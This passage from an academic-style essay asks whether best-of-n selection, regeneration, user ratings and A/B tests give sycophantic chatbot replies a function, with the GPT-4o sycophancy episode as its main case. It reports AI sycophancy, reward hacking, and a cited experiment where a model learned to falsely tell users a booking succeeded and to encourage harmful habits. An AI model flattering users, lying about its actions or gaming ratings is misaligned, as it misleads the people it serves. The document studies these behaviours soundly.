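Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, prove that best-of-n with an imperfect reward model can start to do worse once n passes a certain size. But in their tests with 8,192 drafts per problem, the results depended heavily on the reward model. The OASST reward model lowered accuracy on GSM8K by 5.6% compared with a single draft, while a reward model about five times larger raised it by 13.1%.

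Sriraman and Block (2026) defend best-of-n in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*. Most chat replies can't be checked against a correct answer, so developers often judge them by how often people, or a strong model, prefer them to another reply. Sriraman and Block prove that, by this measure, best-of-n does as well as any method of its kind if the developer chooses n well, although a large n still risks reward hacking. Companies presumably keep n fairly small because every draft costs money, so results with hundreds or thousands of drafts may be a poor guide to what users receive.

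Still, these results make it hard to say in general what best-of-n selects for. An answer chosen from a few drafts by a good scorer may win largely because its reasoning is sound, but one chosen from hundreds by a weak scorer may win because of a quirk that no human reader would care about.

### Flattery among the winners

An early experiment on flattery had mixed results. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong, Korbak and colleagues (2023) used the reward model that helped train Anthropic's Claude 2. They drew 32 responses to each prompt from an earlier Claude model and used the reward model to pick the best of 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 32. For comparison, they used the same reward model but inserted a request for truthful answers into the conversation being scored.

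Without that request, the reward model consistently picked more sycophantic responses. However, two of the three kinds of sycophancy measured became rarer as n grew: giving a wrong answer that the user had suggested, and repeating a user's mistake about who wrote a poem. In these cases, the filter removed some of the sycophancy already in the drafts.

Sharma and colleagues also tested a harder case, in which they instructed the model to agree with users' misconceptions and sampled 4,096 responses to each misconception. An ideal scorer that always favoured truthful responses still selected a sycophantic one for about 25% of the hardest misconceptions, presumably because none of the responses was truthful. The Claude 2 reward model selected a sycophantic response for about 75%.

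*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* suggests that the results were mixed because the same reward model can score agreement higher on some questions and lower on others. The paper used questions on which the user leaned towards a wrong answer. For each question, it used publicly available reward models to score 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user. The agreeing responses had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40% of the prompts. Best-of-n made sycophancy more common on those prompts and less common on the others.

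The team used different instructions to produce the two sets of responses, and acknowledges that the agreeing ones may have scored well because their style was more encouraging. In Sober's terms, the experiment shows selection of agreeing responses but leaves some doubt about whether there was selection for agreement.

### Editing a draft and scoring it again

A developer can test whether flattery helped a logged response win by having a language model remove the flattery and then checking whether the reward model's score falls.

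Unfortunately, rewriting tends to change other things too. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, found that when they asked GPT-4o to change only the sentiment of a text, it nearly always corrected the typos as well. Their solution is to rewrite the text twice, first to remove the trait and then to put it back. They compare the two rewrites with each other and ignore the original. Since both versions have been through the rewriter, neither has the typos. For a draft y that has the trait, the effect of the trait on the score is

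R(y with the trait removed and restored) − R(y with the trait removed)

where R is the score from the reward model.

For example, suppose the admiring reply about quitting scored 2.1 and the runner-up 1.5. The rewriter removes the flattery but also fixes some clumsy punctuation, and the result scores 1.6, enough to win. When the rewriter puts the flattery back, the score rises to 2.3, so the flattery is worth 0.7, not the 0.5 difference between the original and the first rewrite. Without the flattery and with its original punctuation, the reply would have scored about 1.4 and lost.

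This method assumes that the rewriter makes the same sorts of accidental change in both directions, and that these changes affect the score independently of the trait. Even if both assumptions hold, Reber and colleagues prove only that the method gives the right average over many drafts. A developer should therefore test a large sample of winners before drawing conclusions about any one of them.

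Checking the edits themselves also helps. *DynaCF* (2026) normally requires an edited response to share at least 55% of its tokens with the original, and in technical material the edit must preserve every number. If no edit passes the checks, *DynaCF* does not conclude that the trait affected the score. *RewardExplainer* (2026) uses similar edits to search a reward model for flaws that nobody has named in advance. Starting from 50 pairs of responses, it identified six likely ways to get an undeservedly high score from one reward model.

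In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) applied the double rewrite to five traits: length, list formatting, jargon, vagueness and flattery. They made 100 pairs of responses for each trait, scored them with four reward models, and had three people judge each pair. For jargon and vagueness, the reward models' scores went against the majority of judges on more than half the pairs. The models scored the flattering response higher about as often as the judges preferred it, but often in different pairs.

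Bharadwaj and colleagues also tried general-purpose language models as judges. The models chose the flattering version in about 75 to 85% of pairs, while people chose it in about 50%. A company that replaced its reward model with such a judge could therefore select for flattery much more consistently.

### Whether the winner gains a function

This research helps with parts of the checklist, though none of it is about functions. Drafts usually vary, face the same conditions and compete to be the one selected. The double rewrite can show whether a particular trait caused drafts to succeed, at least on average.

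Copying is missing altogether, so on Millikan's theory being chosen gives the winner no new function.

The lack of copying also limits what the process can achieve. In the example with 16 drafts, flattering replies make up 56% of what users receive on the first day and 56% a year later. If the company fine-tunes the model on the winners, however, it introduces copying and makes the filter part of training. Suppose the new model flatters in 56% of its drafts. If the company then filters 16 drafts from that model, an unflattering reply will win only about two times in a million.

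Garson's theory looks more promising, because the system keeps one draft and drops the others. But the system chose the admiring reply before the woman had read it, so neither pleasing her nor misleading her can have caused the choice. The reply had also been through only one comparison, and Roloff requires more. So even on the most favourable theory, it is at best doubtful that best-of-n gives a single reply a function.

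Flattering replies, taken as a recurring kind, have a better claim to a function. They have won many comparisons in other conversations, and these wins explain why they make up 56% of delivered replies rather than 5%. But this stretches Garson's theory somewhat, because the neurons in his examples persist, whereas a kind of reply lasts only in the sense that the system keeps delivering new members of it. Kingsbury's problem also remains, since one win does not help cause the next. Someone who accepts retention without copying, and accepts that a kind can be retained in this way, can say that flattering replies have a function from best-of-n, but others can reasonably disagree.

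The remaining candidates are the model version and the model together with its sampler. All the drafts come from the same model with the same settings, so best-of-n doesn't compare either candidate with an alternative and therefore gives neither a function.

### The score or the reader's approval

If flattering replies get a function from best-of-n, it could be just to score highly with this reward model, since a high score was all they had achieved when the system chose them. This is not very informative, because every kind of reply that regularly wins would have the same function. The double rewrite allows a more specific claim, for example that flattery helps keep such replies in circulation by raising their scores.

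The winning replies may also have a broader function, which is to gain human approval. If training can give a model functions, the reward model's function is presumably to track human approval, and its scores matter to the company only because they stand for that approval.

A detector's function does not usually pass to whatever it detects. A metal detector has the function of finding metal, but a coin does not acquire a function by setting it off. Similarly, the breeders in Griffiths's example wanted fast pigeons, but the actual selection did not give long tails the function of increasing speed.

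The broader view is stronger if the language model and the reward model form a single device, because each delivered reply would then have a derived function of pleasing its reader. But that function would come from the device, not from the comparison between drafts.

The two views differ on what counts as a malfunction. Suppose a vague reply full of jargon scores highly but annoys its reader. The reply failed if its function was to gain approval, but not if its function was to score highly. Such cases may be common. Across the five traits they studied, Bharadwaj and colleagues found that having more of a trait correlated positively with being chosen by a reward model (0.36) but weakly negatively with being chosen by people (−0.12).

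Flattery is less useful for distinguishing the two views, because a flattering reply may both score highly and please its reader. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* treats sycophancy as a feature of human preferences rather than a failure of the reward model. If that is right, a flattering reply that pleases its reader performs its function on either view.

It might also matter why the company still uses the reward model. Suppose the company regularly compares the scores with what users think, and would replace the reward model if the two diverged. User approval would then indirectly help to explain why flattering replies keep being chosen. But this explanation relies on a history of selection among reward models, which is not part of best-of-n sampling. The choice between drafts alone is evidence, at most, that the replies have the narrower function of scoring highly.

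Even the broader function would not be to give good advice. Sriraman and Block point out that when developers have only people's comparisons, it is unclear whether there is any true measure of quality behind them. A reward model trained on such comparisons has, at most, the function of predicting which reply people would prefer when they read it, since the people who made the comparisons did not have to live with the results of following the advice.

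## Regenerated answers and thumbs-up ratings

A reward model picks a draft before anyone has read it, whereas the woman reads the admiring reply and can judge it by how it makes her feel. If she presses the regenerate button, the model answers the same message again, and the new answer replaces the old one in the conversation. Sometimes a chatbot shows two answers side by side, and only the one she picks stays in the conversation. If she presses thumbs-up, the company records her approval, but the answer stays as it is.

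People often call regenerating, picking and rating answers "user feedback", though these actions can mean different things. Someone may ask for a second version of a poem because they enjoyed the first. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026), a framework for evaluating simulated chatbot users, labels requests to regenerate separately from explicit praise and criticism. For theories of function, the main difference is that regenerating and picking determine which answer remains, while rating does not.

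### The arithmetic of regeneration

Suppose that a share p of a model's answers flatter the user. Users keep a flattering answer with probability a and a plain one with probability b. Otherwise they regenerate, and they go on until they get an answer they keep. Every new answer comes from the same weights, so it always has the same chance p of flattering. Among the answers that users keep, the flattering share is

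pa / (pa + (1 − p)b)

If p = 0.2, a = 0.9 and b = 0.6, then 20 of every 100 answers are flattering and 80 are plain. Users keep 18 of the flattering answers and 48 of the plain ones, so flattering answers make up 18 of the 66 kept, or 27%. Users regenerate the other 34. The new answers are flattering, and kept, at the same rates as before, so the share stays at 27% after further rounds.

Only the ratio of a to b affects the share. If users kept just 9% of flattering answers and 6% of plain ones, the share would still be 27%, but they would read about 15 answers on average before keeping one, instead of 1.5. If users kept answers at the original rates but always accepted the second answer when they rejected the first, the share would be about 25%.

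Regeneration is a much weaker filter than the reward model in the earlier example, which raised flattery from 5% to 56% by choosing among 16 drafts. At the rates above, regeneration would raise flattery from 5% to only 7%. One reason is that that reward model always preferred flattery, while these users prefer it only mildly. Another is that users stop at the first acceptable answer instead of choosing the best of 16.

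Regeneration also doesn't change the mix of answers people read. Users have to read an answer before they reject it, so flattering answers still make up 20% of what they read, and the share rises only among the answers they keep. Best-of-n differs because nobody sees the rejected drafts.

The rates here are invented, but a company could estimate the real ones from its logs. It would need to separate plain regeneration from requests such as "make it shorter", which change the prompt and therefore p.

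### What happens to a kept answer

A language model has no memory of the conversation apart from its text. At each turn, it normally receives the transcript so far, including the chatbot's earlier replies, so an answer that the user keeps can affect all the later ones.

In *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.2 write replies at each point in 150 real conversations, and used another model to flag replies that relied too heavily on earlier ones. It flagged 14.3% of the replies, and 39.3% of the conversations contained at least one flagged reply. In one example, a user asked for code that used one method of analysing data and later asked for a different method, but the new code wrongly kept a setting from the old code. Other replies repeated a false claim from earlier in the conversation.

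To check that the earlier replies caused the flagged behaviour, Huang and colleagues replaced them with unrelated text of the same length, kept the user's messages unchanged, and had GPT-5.2 answer again. All 96 flagged cases in the three most common categories disappeared. Because replies vary, a few might have disappeared by chance, but probably not all 96. The earlier replies came from the original logs and were written by older models, but GPT-5.2 still continued from them. In one case it apologised for the filler text as if it had written it.

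Models also tend to stick to their first answer when they can see it. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, asked Google's Gemma 3 12B to choose between two possible latitudes for a city, gave it advice supposedly from another model, and then asked for a final answer. Gemma changed its answer 13.1% of the time when its first answer was visible and 32.5% of the time when it was hidden.

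The evidence that sycophancy carries over is weaker. *Old Habits Die Hard* (Simhi, Barez and colleagues, 2026) gave models series of related questions and measured how often a behaviour in one answer recurred in the next. When users suggested wrong answers, three openly available models agreed about 25% of the time if they had agreed with the previous wrong answer, and about 11% of the time if they had not. The paper adds the probability that a behaviour continues to the probability that it stays absent. A total of 1 means that the previous answer makes no difference. The total was 1.14 for the open models (0.25 + 0.89), but 1.05 for GPT-5 and 0.99 for Claude Opus 4.5.

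Agreement with correct suggestions carried over more, at 1.23 for GPT-5 and 1.40 for Opus. Neighbouring questions were similar, which could produce runs of the same behaviour even if earlier replies had no influence. But when Simhi and colleagues kept the question the same and varied what came before it, a small Llama model still tended to repeat its earlier behaviour. The effect weakened when the questions switched between unrelated topics.

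A kept answer is a clear case of retention because the same words stay in the transcript, much as one of Garson's neurons stays in the brain. A later reply that takes something from a kept answer also involves copying, at least in Millikan's sense. The new code resembled the old code because of the old code, and would have been different if the old code had been different. The four drafts about quitting had no such connection with each other. Kingsbury's conditions are harder to satisfy because they also require the earlier item to cause the later one to exist, and the main cause of a new reply is the user's next message.

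A conversation can therefore contain a short lineage. Suppose the woman keeps the admiring reply because it pleased her, and the next reply is admiring too because the first is in the transcript. The second reply is then admiring partly because an earlier one pleased its reader, which is close to what Millikan's definition requires. However, this lineage normally ends with the conversation. The figures for GPT-5 and Opus also suggest that agreement with users' mistakes rarely spreads this way in stronger models, though praise might.

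### Who gives ratings

Many people have rated an answer at some point, but they rate very few of the answers they get. *Constraining Participation* (2024) surveyed 526 ChatGPT users, and 76% said they had used the thumbs buttons. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) studied 372 Google developers who used an internal coding assistant and found ratings on only 0.6% of turns. In *Understanding Usage and Engagement in AI-Powered Scientific Research Tools* (2026), users rated fewer than 2% of the reports a research tool wrote. Clicks on links in a report were a better predictor than ratings of whether users would come back.

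The few ratings companies receive may also leave out some of the worst answers. *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* (2026) gave people scenarios in which a chatbot had said something potentially harmful. Some of them skipped the thumbs buttons and looked for another way to report it, especially if they thought the buttons were only for voting.

### Accuracy and agreeableness

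Users do object to mistakes they notice. *WildFeedback* (2024), which collected signs of satisfaction and dissatisfaction from real chats, found that dissatisfaction was often about factual errors. Written complaints can also help to correct an answer. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, had models revise answers that real users had criticised. A large model fixed the problem 89% of the time when it saw the criticism and 70% when it did not. A small model fixed it 53% of the time with the criticism and 26% without. These figures are approximate, because another model judged whether each problem was fixed, and its verdicts on real conversations agreed only loosely with a human's.

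But a complaint does not always mean that an answer was bad. Don-Yehiya and colleagues estimate that only 47.9% of the criticism would apply to everyone who asked the same question. As an example of criticism that would not, they describe a user who asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan. Praise is unreliable too. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, found that written praise was rare and that users sometimes gave it because a chatbot had gone along with improper requests, including attempts to get around its safety rules.

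Several experiments have tested whether people prefer agreeable chatbots. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports the one most like a choice between two displayed answers. In it, 500 people talked briefly with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, then chose one to continue with. They chose the sycophantic one 54.6% of the time, compared with a third for an even split. Those who chose it were especially likely to say that it understood them best, but no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants rated sycophantic responses 9% higher in quality than other responses.

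Too much flattery can lower approval, though. In *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026), people rated responses to personal and work conflicts, with the responses ranging from critical to extremely sycophantic. Neutral or mildly supportive responses received higher ratings than critical or sycophantic ones.

Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, found something similar when they randomly assigned 200 people to discuss policy questions with one of four versions of the same model. The version instructed to put accuracy before agreement received an average satisfaction rating of 3.76 out of 5, compared with 4.41 for the ordinary version. Two versions instructed to be sycophantic were rated no higher than the ordinary one, which already agreed with users a good deal. In a separate test, in which a simulated user kept pressing for wrong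 answers, the accurate version ended up correct 81.9% of the time and the ordinary one 59.6%. But people may have disliked the accurate version's tone, so the study does not show that they would choose a less accurate answer to the same question.

The largest study of real ratings, *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), comes mainly from Anthropic and analysed more than 500,000 interactions that Claude users had rated. Conversations that could give users false beliefs, or in which users handed over moral judgements or personal decisions to the chatbot, got a higher proportion of thumbs-up ratings than average. So did those in which users seemed to have adopted a false belief. But the proportion was well below average where users seemed to have acted against their own values, and these users often expressed regret.

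These ratings are voluntary and apply to whole conversations, so we can learn little from them about any one reply. Still, they fit the other evidence fairly well. People mark down the faults they have noticed by the time they give a rating, and they can't easily notice that something they still believe is false.

### Ratings as training data

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small Llama model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one scenario, a user asked the model to book a ticket, but the booking software returned an error that the user could not see. Simulated users tended to rate the model badly if it admitted the error, and over several rounds of training the model learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded.

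In another scenario, users wanted encouragement for harmful habits such as drug use. Even when only 2% of them would reward it, the model learned to recognise those users from their backgrounds and encourage them, while giving the others suitable advice.

Williams and colleagues decided how the simulated users would react, so the experiment cannot show how often real people reward lies or bad advice. They give several reasons why some people would: users enjoy validation, rate an answer before its consequences arrive, can't see everything the chatbot has done, or want it to misbehave. The booking scenario depends on the user giving the chatbot's message a thumbs-up before the trip, without being able to see that the ticket doesn't exist.

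*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta trained a Llama model using the heart emoji, or "Love" reaction, that users of its chatbot can attach to a message. Only about 0.1% of messages receive one. The team trained a reward model to predict these reactions, then used it with reward models for helpfulness and safety to train the Llama model. In a live test, the version trained with the most weight on hearts received 28% more of them than a version trained without them. But too much weight on hearts could also lead the model to end messages with lines like "Bye! Sending Love!" Users often left a heart when closing a conversation warmly, which is probably why goodbyes scored well.

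The hearts had no effect on the messages that received them. A company that only stores ratings has not selected anything, just as a naturalist who writes down which finches look healthy has not selected any finches. Selection begins when someone acts on the ratings. If the company uses them to change the weights, as Meta did here and OpenAI did for the GPT-4o update of April 2025, that is further training, and any function that results is acquired in training.

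### Whether a kept answer gains a function

Regenerating an answer and choosing between displayed answers are both forms of selection. They meet a condition that best-of-n does not, because the user has already read the reply and her pleasure in it can be the reason it stays.

It is harder to tell whether her pleasure was the reason. She may have left the button alone because she had to catch a bus. The flattery made a difference only if she would have regenerated a plainer reply. A company could test this across many users by removing the flattery from the replies shown to a random half of them and comparing how often the two groups regenerate.

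Selection also requires alternatives. If a user keeps the first answer she gets, she hasn't chosen it over any other. If she regenerates once and keeps the second answer, she has chosen it over one alternative, though it may have looked good only because the first was so poor. Showing two answers side by side makes the comparison fairer, since the same person judges both at the same moment.

On Garson's theory, a reply that a user picked over another because it pleased her plausibly has the function of pleasing her. The case for this is stronger than for any draft chosen by a reward model, although Roloff would still object that the reply has been through only one round of selection.

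The case for saying that flattering replies, as a recurring kind, have a function is about as strong as it was under best-of-n, since many separate choices explain why they make up 27% of kept answers instead of 20%. If the kind does have a function, that function is more informative than scoring highly, because the replies were kept because of their effect on readers.

Regeneration gives a model version no advantage, because the same weights produced both the kept answer and the discarded one. The exception is a side-by-side display of answers from different versions, where the user's choice also counts as a vote on which version the company should keep.

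## A/B tests and the choice of which model stays in service

When a company chooses between two versions of a model, it keeps or drops each set of weights as a whole. It runs more copies of the version it chooses, so more people get their answers from that version. If the admiring reply about quitting came from a version being tested, the woman's return the next day would count slightly in that version's favour, even if she never pressed thumbs-up.

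### How a live comparison works

In an A/B test, software decides at random which version each user gets. Besides ratings and choices between displayed answers, the company can compare how often each version's users come back. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports that in early 2023 OpenAI began tracking how often people used ChatGPT, and that some staff disliked this. By April 2025, the share of people who returned daily or weekly had become an important measure.

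Suppose 10,000 people use the old version and 10,000 use the new one, and 50% of the first group and 52% of the second come back the next day. If the versions were equally attractive, chance would produce a gap at least this large only about one time in 200. With 1,000 people in each group, chance would produce such a gap more than a third of the time.

Because people are randomly assigned a version, the groups differ only by chance in everything else. A reliably higher return rate in the new version's group therefore shows that the new version caused the increase. The blog post *Turning a big dial and constantly looking back at the audience* points out that companies can measure such effects within weeks, but that an average improvement may hide harm to a vulnerable minority.

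Return visits can also reflect some consequences that ratings don't, because someone who later learns that the advice was bad may stop using the chatbot. However, the test has to last long enough, and a one-week test would end before the woman had any trouble paying her rent.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

By the spring of 2025, OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year. For each one, engineers trained the model further, often testing many small changes separately before combining them. The changes in the April update included better use of memory, fresher data and an extra reward signal from thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

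According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the engineers made many candidate versions, kept the handful that scored highest on tests of intelligence and safety, and then tried these on users. Four employees said that one version, which staff called HH, stood out because users preferred its responses and were more likely to return to it daily.

Expert testers also talk to a new version before launch, in what OpenAI calls a "vibe check". Accounts differ on how clearly they saw the problem with HH. OpenAI says nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during this testing, and that some testers were more concerned about a change in tone and style. But Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found HH too eager to validate users and to keep conversations going. Three employees said the team set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy.

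On either account, OpenAI's launch checks included no test for sycophancy, and the company had to decide whether a few people's impressions should block an update that had done well on everything it measured. Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, finds the decision to launch unsurprising, because researchers and engineers are used to trusting measurements over gut feeling. OpenAI says it launched the update because the users who had tried it responded well.

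The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone the next day. Users soon complained that ChatGPT praised them too much. When one of them mockingly proposed a café that would serve soggy cereal, the chatbot replied that the idea had potential. Late on Sunday, OpenAI tried to reduce the flattery by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

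That earlier version, which staff called GG, was also somewhat sycophantic. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, acknowledged this when he said that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too flattering. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI did not return to an even earlier version because it would have lost GG's improvements in mathematics, science and coding. GG's flattery stayed in service because it came with those improvements, so there was selection of the flattery but not selection for it.

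### What training did and what the release did

Training made HH sycophantic, and the decision to release it determined how many people would use it. If OpenAI had released another candidate instead, HH would have been just as sycophantic, but hardly anyone would have read its replies. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the episode, attributed the flattery to too much emphasis on short-term feedback. That explains why HH flattered users, but the A/B results and the decision to trust them are also needed to explain why the flattery reached so many users.

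The two causes are easy to confuse because users' ratings played a part in both the training and the A/B test.

A model's success in service can also affect how a company trains its next version. *Sam Altman's Sprint to Correct OpenAI's Direction and Fend Off Google*, a Wall Street Journal article by Schechner, Jin and Hagey (2025), reports that OpenAI trained GPT-4o partly on users' choices between pairs of answers, which ChatGPT showed millions of times a day. The model's popularity then led engineers to keep using such signals in later updates, although some staff had warned that overusing them could make the model unsafe.

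The training methods seem to form a lineage. Engineers reused a method because its model did well with users, and would presumably have dropped it if the model had done badly. If people liked the earlier model partly because it was agreeable, then later models are agreeable partly because that one was. This comes closer to Millikan's definition than a series of delivered drafts does, since one success helps cause the next.

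### The withdrawal and return of GPT-4o

In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 as ChatGPT's default model. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025), the change cut sycophantic replies from 14.5% to less than 6% on prompts designed to provoke them. The company acknowledged that reducing sycophancy can reduce user satisfaction.

Many users wanted GPT-4o back. Goldman (2025), in *GPT-5’s model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI*, mentions people who had relied on older models as therapists, friends and romantic partners. Within days, Altman said GPT-4o would return for Plus subscribers. TechRadar's *So many ChatGPT users have said they're missing the older GPT-4o model* reported that he admitted the company had underestimated how much people cared about some of the things they liked in it. Soon afterwards, VentureBeat's *OpenAI brings GPT-4o back as a default for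 all paying ChatGPT users* reported that all paying users could choose it without changing a setting.

OpenAI (2026) later said it had restored GPT-4o because some subscribers needed more time to move their work, particularly creative work, to the new model, and some preferred GPT-4o's warmth and conversational style. So we have an explicit statement that users valued a particular trait, which we don't have for the choice of HH. But the people who complained were not a random sample, and valuing warmth is different from valuing flattery.

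OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT again in February 2026, when only 0.1% of users were still choosing it each day, a share Fortune (2026) put at about 100,000 people. The model's potential for harm was apparently another reason. *Inside OpenAI’s decision to kill the AI model that people loved*, a Wall Street Journal article reprinted by To Vima, reports that OpenAI officials found this potential hard to contain. Outside developers could still use GPT-4o through OpenAI's API (OpenAI, *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*), so the weights remained in service.

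GPT-4o's warmth could still have a function even though the model had few users. Griffiths argues that a trait can gain a function even while it is becoming rarer. He gives the example of "doves", animals that retreat from any serious fight. When aggressive "hawks" arrive, doves become less common but do not die out, because they avoid injury. For Griffiths, this is enough to make avoiding injury a function of their behaviour. Similarly, GPT-4o's warmth helps to explain why ChatGPT still offered the model between August and February.

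The warmth may also have spread to other models. OpenAI says that feedback about GPT-4o directly shaped the personalities of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. But the developers knew which trait users wanted and tried to reproduce it, so the developers' intentions, as well as selection, can explain the trait's function in the later models.

### Routers, leaderboards and newer versions

GPT-5 launched with a router, a program that decides which of several models answers each message. OpenAI trains the router continuously on signals including when users switch models, how often they prefer a response, and measured correctness. If users keep switching away from a model when they ask for health advice, the router may learn to send that model fewer health questions, which would reduce its share of conversations without changing its weights.

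A router is a poorer test of a model than an A/B test. It deliberately sends harder questions to the stronger model, so the models do not face the same conditions. As Goldman explains, some of the models are also weaker but cheaper to run, and one of these could get many questions just because it saves the company money. Its function would then have little to do with pleasing users.

Public leaderboards also let companies compare versions. On the website LMArena, visitors see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. According to Lambert, *The Leaderboard Illusion*, a paper led by the research group Cohere Labs, examines how companies may have exploited the site's lack of transparency to raise their scores.

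A company that tries several private variants on such a site and keeps the one with the most votes is selecting among versions. If it then puts the winner into its chatbot, the votes help to explain why people are using that version. But if it publishes the winner's score and gives customers a different variant, the votes explain only the score.

Companies can also choose a version for its accuracy. Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 Instant replaced GPT-5.3 Instant as ChatGPT's default in May 2026, though paying users could keep the old model for three months. OpenAI said the new model made 52.5% fewer false claims on high-stakes prompts in areas such as medicine and law. If OpenAI released it for that reason, it selected for accuracy, even if users did not notice the difference.

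### Whether a version gains a function

Choosing a version by A/B test does better on the checklist than choosing drafts or keeping answers. The candidates differ, random assignment gives them comparable users, and only one can become the default. The test can also show that a version had an effect, such as bringing users back, before the company chose it. The company then installs the same weights on more machines because of what the copies in the test did. The later copies therefore meet Millikan's conditions fairly directly, and Garson's wider theory is not needed.

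The bearer is the version, since the company both tests and copies it. Strictly speaking, users in the test interact with a package that includes the weights, the sampler and the system prompt. For example, OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* report that in January 2026 the company made GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational by changing its system prompt. If a company compared two prompts on the same weights, the bearer would be the weights together with the prompt.

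Griffiths's account of artifacts helps show what such a version is for. Designers usually choose among alternatives they only imagine, and they can be wrong about how these would perform. For example, old racing cars had tapered tails that were supposed to reduce drag but didn't. On Griffiths's view, the tails still had the function of reducing drag, because they reduced it in the imagined world where the designers compared the alternatives. In trial and error, people instead choose among things that exist, according to how they actually perform.

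Both processes contributed to HH. The engineers presumably expected better memory and fresher data to make it more useful, and those features have the functions they had in mind. The A/B test then compared versions by their actual effects on people, so it could have given a function to a trait that none of the engineers wanted, such as the flattery.

Griffiths defines an artifact's fitness as its tendency to be reproduced, not how well it does its intended job. The two usually go together because people copy tools that work. But people may return to a chatbot because it gives good advice or because it flatters them. If the company uses return visits to decide which version to copy, that version's function is to bring people back in either case.

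*A/B testing could lead LLMs to retain users* raises a similar concern without the theory of functions. The post argues that if companies release only the updates that improve user retention, they will gradually favour models that keep people using them, perhaps by agreeing with them or by ending answers with needless follow-up questions. It compares this process to evolution but describes it as weak, because each decision to release or reject an update provides only one bit of information. According to the post, A/B tests had probably not done much to shape models by late 2025.

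Lambert is more sceptical. Leading people who train models' behaviour told him they weren't considering user retention at all. That may well be true, but they don't necessarily decide which version to release. If retention affects that decision, models are selected for it even if the trainers don't aim at it. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT circulated a memo whose goals included raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year.

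The evidence since then is mixed. Axios reports that GPT-5.5 Instant asks fewer unnecessary follow-up questions than its predecessor when people want casual advice, which is the opposite of what the post predicted.

### Which difference won the test

An A/B test shows that one version did better than another, but it seldom shows which trait was responsible. HH differed from GG in memory, data, flattery and probably much else. For a simpler case, suppose a new version differs from the old one only in that it remembers earlier conversations better and flatters more. As before, 50% of people return to the old version and 52% to the new one. At least four explanations fit this result. The table shows what percentage of people would return to each version under each explanation, including two versions the company did not test.

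| Version | Memory did it | Flattery did it | It took both | Either was enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old version | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Better memory only | 52% | 50% | 50% | 52% |
| More flattery only | 50% | 52% | 50% | 52% |
| New version, with both | 52% | 52% | 52% | 52% |

The ordinary test covers only the first and last rows, which are the same in every column, so it cannot distinguish between the columns. If memory alone caused the win, the flattery was incidental and gets no function from the test. If flattery alone caused it, the same is true of the memory. If both were needed, both helped the new version win and both can have a function. The last column is harder to interpret, because either trait alone would have been enough for the new version to win.

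The company could tell these explanations apart by testing all four versions on groups of similar size. But the number of versions doubles with each added difference, so ten differences would require 1,024. The company could instead start with the new version and remove one difference at a time, which takes only ten extra versions. This works for the first three columns. In the last column, removing either trait alone doesn't change the result, so the company might wrongly conclude that neither had helped.

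Testing each change separately before combining them, as OpenAI did with the April update, has a different weakness. If only the two changes together bring people back, testing either one alone will show no effect. These tests can miss side effects in the same way, and OpenAI says the combination of changes may have tipped GPT-4o into sycophancy.

It is also hard to make two versions that differ in only one trait. If engineers leave out the reward signal from users' ratings, the model may be less flattering, but its answers may also be shorter or more formal. Changing only the system prompt leaves the weights unchanged, but one new line can affect how the model answers every question.

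A better design would give everyone the same version and use the double rewrite on its replies. A random half of users would see replies with the flattery removed, and the rest would see replies with it removed and then restored. If the second group returned more often, the flattery would be the likely cause.

Flattery can explain a release only if it improved the A/B test results and those results affected the company's decision. There is good evidence that the second condition held for HH. OpenAI says it released the model despite testers' doubts because users had responded positively.

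The evidence for the first is only indirect. The Wall Street Journal article reports that early versions of GPT-4o trained heavily on user signals showed little improvement on internal tests of science and reasoning, which suggests that people liked their manner more than their ability. But those tests did not cover HH, and HH's users may have come back because it retained what they had told it.

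## Which selection is the most recent, and what happens to earlier functions

By the end of April 2025, OpenAI had trained HH, tested it on users, released it and begun to withdraw it. Selection could have acted on its flattery at each of these steps. If only recent selection determines what a trait is for, we need to know how recent the selection must be, and whether a later selection cancels the effect of an earlier one.

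### Two definitions of recent selection

Philosophers turned to recent selection partly because ancient selection may have favoured a trait for an effect that is not its function today. Schwartz (1999), in *Proper Function and Recent Selection*, repeats some of Godfrey-Smith's examples. Bones may have begun as stores of phosphate, and the organs that some eels use to stun prey may have begun as sense organs.

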